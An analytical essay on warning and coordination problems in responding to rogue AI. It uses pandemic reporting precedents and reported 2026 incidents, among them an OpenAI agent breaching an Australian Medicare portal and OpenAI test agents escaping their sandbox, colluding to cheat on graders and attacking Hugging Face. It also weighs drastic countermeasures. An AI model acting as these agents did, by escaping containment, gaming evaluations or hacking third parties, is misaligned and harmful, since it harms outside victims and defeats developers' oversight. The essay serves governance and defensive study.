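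Indonesia's quarrel over H5N1 bird flu was about what it got in return for sharing virus samples. The country had more human deaths from the virus than any other, and it had been sending samples free of charge to laboratories in the WHO's influenza network. The laboratories passed viruses on to vaccine makers, and an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia could expect to pay a high price for that vaccine in a pandemic, if it could get any, because rich countries had reserved much of the world's production capacity. In early 2007 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that Indonesia would stop sharing samples.

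That decision put Indonesians at risk along with everyone else, because the laboratories needed fresh samples to see whether the virus was getting better at infecting people. It was also an effective bargaining move. In 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted a framework under which vaccine makers that receive flu samples sign contracts and choose from a list of commitments. The options include donating a tenth of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO or reserving that share at an affordable price.

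South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on November 24, 2021, about two weeks after the earliest known sample was taken. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day. The European Union and the United States soon also restricted travel, including from countries that had not yet found a case. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so the variant was already in Europe when South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

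South Africa's Omicron report is the clearest case of a reporter being harmed by its own warning, but it fits the theory poorly, because South Africa reported even though other countries had restricted travel a year earlier when it announced the Beta variant. Its scientists worked in a network of laboratories that routinely published their findings, and Botswana had detected Omicron independently, so the news was unlikely to stay secret for long. SARS, by contrast, began among people who could be ordered not to talk. The number of people who know about a problem, and whether their employer or government can silence them, may matter as much as the size of the expected losses.

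That is a reason for AI developers to worry, because a rogue agent's activity may be recorded only in one company's logs, which few of its employees may ever read.

### Trading samples for vaccines

After SARS, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, which have bound nearly every country since 2007. When a country learns of a possible emergency, it has 48 hours to assess it. The regulations list four questions:

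- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Certain diseases, including SARS, must always be reported. The last question is odd because a country that expects to be punished for reporting is more likely to be required to report.

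The regulations also try to change the incentives. The WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and can ask a government to confirm or deny them within 24 hours, which raises q. To lower C, the regulations say that countries should not restrict travel or trade more than the evidence justifies, and must give the WHO their reasons for any serious restrictions. The Omicron bans showed that these rules give little protection. The regulations contain no penalties for hiding an outbreak or for banning flights from a country that reported one.

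The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on May 20, 2025, and which the WHO says is legally binding, would do more to raise b. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access during a pandemic to a target of 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they were producing, with at least 10% as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

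Poorer countries want this in writing because of COVAX, the international program meant to distribute COVID-19 vaccines fairly. COVAX had money and widespread political support, but it had no way to make anyone deliver doses. Rich countries signed contracts with manufacturers first, and India, whose Serum Institute was COVAX's main early supplier, held back exports during its own outbreak. COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't ship its billionth until mid-January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

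The agreement can't take effect until countries finish an annex on how samples would be exchanged for vaccines. They had meant to adopt the annex in May 2026. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes the positions at the start of the ninth round in November. The African group wants access to pathogens tied to a share of the benefits. It has proposed that countries or regions keep the samples and data, and that manufacturers get access only after accepting conditions on the data and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, much the same complaint it made in 2007.

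Virtually every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round, not just Africa, demanded contracts (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Shortly beforehand, the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

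Each side has a point. A company can design some vaccines from a genetic sequence alone, so a country that keeps its samples has less to bargain with than Indonesia had in 2007, particularly if someone else has posted the sequence online. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding data somewhere is different from having lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster once they can see what they get back. The second point seems right about countries' motives. But if a manufacturer has to sign a contract before seeing the data, that could delay its work by days during an outbreak, unless it signs beforehand.

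The September round also ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Members now intend to finish in time for the WHO's assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), seven and a half years after COVID-19 appeared.

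The United States will probably not take part. It rejected amendments to the health regulations in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026, after years as its largest funder. American companies make a large share of the world's newest vaccines, so its absence would make the bargain worth less to the countries that would supply the samples.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

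Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email |
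| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach, but for up to 54 of those days it seems not to have known about it. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the company became aware of the breach after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has also admitted that it could have reacted sooner to that attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incentive to conceal incidents can't directly explain a delay in discovering one. It may explain part of the delay indirectly, since a company that would rather not have to report incidents has less reason to search for them.

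The other 29 days or more are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew that its agent had found a way to run commands on a government server, and that others might find the same flaw. It may have spent some of that time working out what had happened, but the agency could have fixed the flaw without a full explanation.

OpenAI emailed the warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until someone did the daily check. The agency needed four more days to confirm the flaw, and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The health regulations deal with this problem by requiring every country to have an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. AI developers should likewise know in advance where to report problems with their own AI.

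Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026) and criticized the delay of nearly three months. OpenAI published an apology on September 28. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologized to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government set up a taskforce and gained an argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. Other developers could conclude that they should report sooner, or that OpenAI would have been better off never looking through its old logs. Albanese's emphasis on the delay supports the first conclusion, because he placed part of the blame on F and not on C.

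Governments can also have reasons to keep quiet. The messages show that staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An agency can reasonably stay quiet for a few days while it repairs its server, but other agencies with similar websites could have used the warning in that time.

### What AI developers have to report

Developers already share some information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs a channel for its members to exchange warnings. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, the channel covers flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could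 cause large-scale harm.

An AI agent that attacks a third party doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The second covers attacks on models, so the Medicare breach, which a model carried out, falls outside it. The agent's developer could report its hacking ability as a dangerous capability, but that would inform other developers of the ability without telling Services Australia about the breach. The forum's channel is a club good, and the likely victims of a rogue AI are mostly not members. The forum also takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments.

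Two sets of rules do require reports to governments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and most of the leading American developers have signed it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
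| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

SB 53 probably didn't apply to the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A rogue AI that quietly copies itself from server to server might injure nobody until it was too late to stop, so a law meant to give early warning would need to cover some incidents that haven't yet hurt anyone.

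The EU's category of cybersecurity breaches is a better fit. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by August 17, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. But it is less clear whether the code covers an unreleased model that breaks into a website outside Europe. Under both sets of rules, the developer reports to public authorities and does not have to warn the victim.

All these deadlines start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident. They would have made no difference to the first 54 days in the Medicare case, and they give companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents. Requiring developers to search past logs at regular intervals would fix this, though somebody would have to check that the searches were thorough.

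The NIST slides warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This problem is fairly easy to address, and under the EU code the developer sends a short initial report and adds details later. The slides also advise against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally create a duty to report, presumably because companies would then share less. This is harder to address, because a government that promises never to use what companies tell each other gives up some of its ability to find out what they hid.

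*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, by Buie-Moltz, quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school, who also worries about this. He says the worst outcome would be companies hiding flaws because a report might automatically lead to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where a manufacturer often knows about a defect before customers or regulators can. A good recall system makes it worthwhile to come forward and penalizes companies that don't. In the model's terms, Laseter wants a low C, and Parker wants a high F as well. Parker's version is better, since a low C alone leaves a company with little to lose by waiting to see whether anyone notices. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would add a national duty to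 report incidents in the United States.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also lowers C by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it with a series of short extensions. The current one ends on December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long extension has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants the bill to limit government pressure on social media companies.

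The uncertainty offers a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen much change in sharing, although the law's status may have discouraged newcomers. That suggests legal risk deters new companies from sharing more than it makes existing members quit, but the evidence is weak because the protection has been in force for most of the period. Daniel thinks Congress should update the law's definitions, although they arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI.

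### When a warning could help an attacker

Some warnings are dangerous to publish. A notice that a certain lock can be picked helps burglars until people change their locks. If most warnings about AI were like this, defenders would often be right to keep quiet.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They urged everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which doesn't share the weaknesses, and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made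 the discoveries.

The companies told the public about the problem and how to respond, but withheld the details an attacker would need. In July, Anthropic had been far more open about two other attacks on encryption. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in detail, and neither affected any system in use. The difference makes sense, because the details of an attack are most dangerous while people still depend on the system it would break.

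Partial disclosure also causes problems. On December 2, the National Security Agency called for an immediate switch to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. The price of Bitcoin plunged. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, helped outsiders somewhat. Its chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). A vague warning is much more useful when a second, independent body can see the secret evidence and vouch for it.

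Secrecy also helps only for a limited time, because others may find the same weaknesses and not tell anyone. Two companies found them independently within months of each other, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The argument for secrecy is weaker still for most warnings about a rogue AI. Keeping a cryptographic flaw secret can stop attackers from learning of it, but a rogue AI already knows how it broke in. Publishing the method could still help imitators, and a public announcement would let the rogue AI know that someone had noticed it. Because of these risks, the first warning should often be private, but it should still go to likely targets and to the companies that might be hosting the AI.

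Because the two companies withheld the dates of their discoveries, nobody outside the companies and the government can check how promptly they reported them. The exact dates might reveal something about how fast unreleased models are improving, but they would not help anyone break encryption. A government could record when it receives each report and publish the dates after the danger has passed, so that a developer that delayed a warning for a month would expect people to find out.

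## Disagreement over who should respond and how

Defenders who have all heard the same warning and would all contribute their share to a response can still fail to act because they disagree. They may argue about whether the threat is real, who is behind it, who has the authority to respond, and who should bear the damage the response causes. A defender who loses patience with these arguments may also act alone and make things worse.

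### Who is behind it

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises the American research organization RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the US president's most senior security advisers. The "Robot Insurgency" scenario opens after a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

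Before the players knew the culprit, their advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response the players favored | China's place in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

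The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If it guessed wrong about which to do, it would waste effort and either make an enemy of a partner it needed or seek help from an enemy.

Uncertainty over whether China or a rogue AI is responsible for an incident can paralyze people who agree about everything except the odds. Suppose that, compared with waiting, confronting China gains 10 if China is responsible and loses 20 if a rogue AI is responsible. Cooperating with China gains 10 if a rogue AI is responsible and loses 10 if China is responsible. Let p be the probability that China is responsible. Confronting China is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 67%. Cooperating is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive only when p is below 50%. An adviser who puts p at 40% wants to cooperate, one who puts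 it at 70% wants to confront China, and one who puts it at 60% wants to wait for more evidence.

Waiting also does harm because a rogue AI keeps spreading, and if that harm exceeds 2 in this example, waiting is not the best choice for any value of p. But a rogue AI could gain a lot of time by leaving clues that point to China, even if the clues convinced no one and only kept the advisers undecided.

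The players also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen defenses around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate datacenters that the attacker might have entered, and make plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating datacenters is probably the most useful step against a rogue AI, since it can stop the attacker from spreading before anyone has proved what it is. The players doubted that the government could do much of this selectively. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines.

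The players still disagreed after they learned the culprit's identity. In all four runs they wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how, and they wished a private channel to China for this kind of emergency already existed. They also had no rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous, as a form of civil defense. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

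Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. Everyone played an American, so the exercises can't show whether China would have accepted an offer to cooperate. Identifying the culprit could also take much longer than the week it took in the scenario. The creator of the Conficker worm was still unidentified when the official review came out in 2011, more than two years after the worm appeared.

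### How close the danger is

Defenders can also disagree about the danger itself. Two experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest that some of these disagreements matter much more than others. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten and had each group try to prevent a catastrophe by buying poker chips. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The players could announce non-binding targets and pledges beforehand.

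The safe number was 150 chips in half of the groups. In the other half, a computerized wheel picked it at random between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips.

| What the players knew beforehand | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold and the size of the loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The threshold, but only that the loss would be €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
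| The size of the loss, but not the threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four left the chance of catastrophe at 80% or more. Players who did not know the threshold had pledged slightly more than those who did, but most of them bought less than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared narrower and wider ranges for a threshold centred on 150. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups eliminated their risk of catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups suffered the catastrophe.

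A short calculation explains the sudden change. Suppose a group is on course to buy enough chips for the highest possible threshold. A player who buys one fewer saves €0.95, which is the €1 price minus the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, buying one fewer also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which costs the player €15/w on average. Holding back therefore pays when 15/w is less than 0.95, which means when w is greater than about 15.8. Players thus gain by holding back if the range is 20, but not if it is 10.

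Real defenders would know even less than these players, who at least knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold was particularly harmful when players did not know the probabilities either. Groups did better when players showed early that they were willing to contribute.

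For a rogue AI, the threshold might be the share of its servers that defenders must cut off to keep it from recovering. The experiments suggest that defenders could cooperate without agreeing on whether the AI would kill thousands of people or millions, as long as they knew how much effort would stop it. But the effort needed is harder to know than the death toll, and better estimates would help little until they were quite precise. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead, for example with trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty.

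In both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments the smallest possible loss was €10, so neither tested doubts about whether the danger was real. But the game's payoffs give a rough idea of the effect such doubts would have. If the threshold is known and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who also buys 15 pays €6 and gets back €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. That is worth paying to avoid a €15 loss only if the player thinks there is at least a 35% chance that the danger is real. One sceptic could therefore make a group with nine believers miss the threshold, unless the believers bought extra chips to make up the shortfall. In both groups that missed a known threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

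### Who has the authority to act

A company is mostly free to defend its own computers as it likes, but stopping a rogue AI would probably require someone to enter computers that belong to other people.

The main obstacle in American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter or damage a computer without authorization, including many computers abroad. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* sorts common tactics by whether the law allows them. A company can legally set up decoy files, record the traffic on its own network, and encrypt its data. It probably can't legally track the attacker's machine, wipe its memory, or flood it with traffic unless the government or a court is involved. A good motive might not be a defense, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the purpose of access was irrelevant to whether it was authorized.

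The prohibition on hacking back has a sensible basis, because attackers often work through rented servers and hijacked home routers, and a company that strikes back may hit an innocent person's computer. This is even more likely with a rogue AI, which would own no computers except through human helpers. Stener notes in *Delegating Hacking Back* that Congress has twice declined to let private organizations hack back, citing concerns about identifying the attacker, foreign policy and immunity.

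Companies can act lawfully through the courts. In 2020 a federal court allowed Microsoft to disable the servers that controlled Trickbot, one of the world's largest networks of infected computers, and to stop its operators from leasing more. In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 websites belonging to a password-stealing service under another court order. Against a rogue AI, this would work best if most of its servers were within the reach of one country's courts and it could not move to new ones before a company obtained an order. A company can also work on another company's network with written permission, which would be much quicker if the two had agreed on it beforehand.

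The US government is preparing to use private companies for offensive operations. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, orders the creation of a program in which vetted companies would spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers. The companies would act under federal control and need written approval for each operation. They would have to stop if they found they had hit an American person or system by mistake. The officials who run the program could not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone.

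The plan would let a government lend its authority to companies, but it would work poorly against most rogue AIs. A system that escaped from a lab in California and ran on servers in Virginia would not be foreign, and an AI acting for itself probably would not count as a criminal group. Approving operations one at a time would also be slow against an AI that could copy itself to new machines within minutes. Some bills would give governments direct power to shut AI systems down.

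Governments also face legal limits when the computers are in another country. International law lets a state respond to another state's wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal. But Schmitt's *“Below the Threshold” Cyber Operations* lists attribution to a state among the conditions for using them, and a rogue AI may have no state behind it. The plea of necessity fits better, since it can excuse an otherwise unlawful act even where countermeasures and self-defense are unavailable. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center on cyber defense, says in *Plea of necessity* that the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril".

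That test is hard to meet early, when intervening would do the most good. A rogue AI on 20 servers in one foreign datacenter may not yet be an imminent peril, and the host country could still deal with it. By the time the peril is plainly grave and imminent, the AI may be on 20 million machines in a hundred countries.

### Who bears the damage

Permission to respond does not settle who pays for any harm the response causes. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the August memorandum, warns that companies in the program may still face lawsuits at home. The anti-hacking law exempts law enforcement agencies' activities, but it is unclear how far the exemption protects private companies working for them. A US government contract also does not protect companies from prosecution in the country where the target computers are. The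 memorandum contains no promise to cover the companies' losses or compensate bystanders, such as the owners of intermediate servers, who may learn of an operation only when something breaks.

In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not yet decided how to pay or protect the companies in the program. A firm with a profitable business to lose has good reason to stay out until the government has decided both.

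The same problem arises when a defender acts on its own property. Suppose a rogue AI has taken over part of a datacenter. Closing the building would cost the owner 5 and its customers 20, but it would spare the world an expected loss of 100, of which the owner's share is 1. Everyone else wants the building closed, but the owner keeps it open. If a fund compensated the owner and the customers, the world would still be 75 better off, but someone would have to pay into the fund.

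Suppose instead that the decision belongs to an outsider who bears none of the 25 in damage. The outsider will close the building to prevent a loss of 100, which is right, but also to prevent a loss of 10, which is wrong. So while there will be too few interventions if those who bear the damage decide, there may be too many if somebody else does.

### The danger of acting too soon

Even a defender that cares equally about everyone can intervene when it shouldn't, because it can be mistaken. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning actors, any of whom could take a step that affects them all. If each relies on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, which they call the unilateralist's curse.

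Suppose that ten governments could each take some drastic step against a suspected rogue AI, that the step would do more harm than good, and that each government has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 governments it would be 92%. The most mistaken government in effect decides for all of them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

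The volunteer's dilemma resembles the unilateralist's curse in that one actor is enough, but it leads to too little action rather than too much. Volunteers hold back because they would bear the burden of a step that helps everyone. The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no one is selfish, and it gets worse when people other than the one who acts bear most of the damage.

An obvious remedy is to require more than one actor to agree. The table is based on ten hypothetical governments that judge independently. Each has a 5% chance of approving a harmful step and a 60% chance of approving a necessary one.

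| Governments that must agree | Chance that they take a harmful step | Chance that they take a necessary step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |
| 6 | less than 0.001% | 63% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.6% |

Requiring two or three approvals removes most of the danger with almost no downside, whereas requiring unanimity would block nearly everything. This result depends on the governments making independent judgments. If all ten relied on the same faulty intelligence, or on evidence that the rogue AI had planted, they might all make the same mistake, and a second approval would add little protection. The rule also works only if governments follow it, since each could still act alone.

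*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the original argument, objects that acting without society's consent has often been beneficial. It quotes Bostrom and his coauthors' admission that historical experience does not clearly support their remedy. The SARS outbreak supports this objection. Jiang Yanyong, a surgeon, told the press against his government's wishes that Beijing's case count was false, and this made other countries safer. A rule requiring his colleagues' agreement might have kept him quiet.

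The objection is persuasive for warnings, which others can check and correct, but much less so for steps that nobody can undo.

### Three drastic options

A second RAND publication, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options for the United States to act alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. They are meant for use against an AI that has already spread across the globe and threatens a catastrophe.

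An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics over a wide area. Its effect is uncertain because buildings and modern equipment provide varying protection. The pulse would probably cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. If the AI had protected machines or backups, the pulse might also leave people worse off against it by destroying the computers they needed to fight it.

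Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is probably infeasible, particularly without help from many organizations abroad. The attempt would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

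The last option is specialized AI built to fight the rogue. One version would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue needs, and another would hunt for the rogue and delete it. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work and less destructive than the other two, but highly speculative. The hunter would have an advantage because its owners could give it whole datacenters to run on, while the rogue would have to scavenge for computing power. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under control might also make it too weak to win.

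Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The tools' unreliability makes the unilateralist's curse more worrying, because if using them would rarely do more good than harm, a government that decides to use one has probably misjudged the situation.

The number of actors who could make that mistake varies greatly between the options. Only a handful of countries could create an electromagnetic pulse over a large part of the world, and all of them would have to fear retaliation. Hardly anyone could shut down the whole internet, because many organizations would have to help and many of them have something like a veto, though a single government might still cut off its own country in a panic.

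Specialized AI is the option most exposed to the curse because many governments and companies could try to build one, and the price will fall as AI improves. Any one that succeeded could release it alone, and recalling it might be impossible. Vermeer treats a built-in off switch as optional for the version that uses up processing power, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Other defenders would see an unfamiliar program breaking into computers around the world and could easily mistake it for another rogue AI or an attack by the country that released it.

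### Too little action or too much

Whether a task gets too little action or too much depends mostly on who bears the downsides and how many actors could do it alone.

| Task | Likely error | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending an early warning | Too little | The sender takes the blame |
| Turning away a suspicious customer | Too little | The provider loses the revenue |
| Isolating one's own datacenter | Too little | The owner and its customers bear the damage |
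| Removing the AI from other people's computers | Too little by companies, possibly too much by states | Companies fear prosecution and lawsuits, which restrain states less |
| Shutting down the whole internet | Too little, if it were ever justified | Too many organizations would have to cooperate |
| Retaliating against a suspected country | Too much | One government can start it on weak evidence |
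| Releasing an AI that spreads by itself | Too much | Many could do it and nobody might be able to undo it |
| Causing an electromagnetic pulse | Too much | One government decides and the whole world bears the damage |

The tasks in the first three rows are fairly inexpensive and mostly reversible. For example, a provider that turns away an innocent customer can apologize and restore the account. It makes sense to let defenders do these tasks on their own judgment and to compensate them when they are wrong. Retaliation, self-spreading AI and electromagnetic pulses should instead require approval from at least two or three parties that have examined the evidence separately.

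One kind of error can also lead to the other. If providers and datacenter owners hold back while a rogue AI is small, governments may later have to choose among the drastic options with poor evidence and little time to consult anyone.

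## What defenders did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, several companies had a chance to stop a rogue AI while it was still small. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment. Hundreds of them then worked together to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had neither ordered nor noticed the attack, so the agents fit the definition of a rogue AI. All the companies involved had reason to want the attack stopped, which makes the incident a fair test of whether defenders act on a shared interest.

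### The attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. They cite an estimate that 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. The agents worked out the answers within hours, but they believed a grader would also check how they had got them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

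| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the software service that the agents have misused offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes testing |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off on July 13 |
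| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and investigates |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that it matches |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The July 9 start date comes from Hugging Face, as reported in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI dates the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems to July 11. The agents ran commands on 41 servers there, gained administrator-level access to some systems, and copied some private data and code.

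### Hugging Face acts in its own interest

Hugging Face responded without waiting for others to act. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and hired outside specialists. Olson's theory predicts this response, because the company was protecting its own property.

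Hugging Face's public warning also helped many others. The company published it three days after cutting the agents off, before it knew whether the attack had affected customers' data. It also told the police and advised users to change their access credentials. Most companies are reluctant to report early, but the warning probably did Hugging Face little harm. A victim has less blame to fear than the developer of the attacking AI, and Hugging Face could hardly have asked its users to change their credentials without explaining why.

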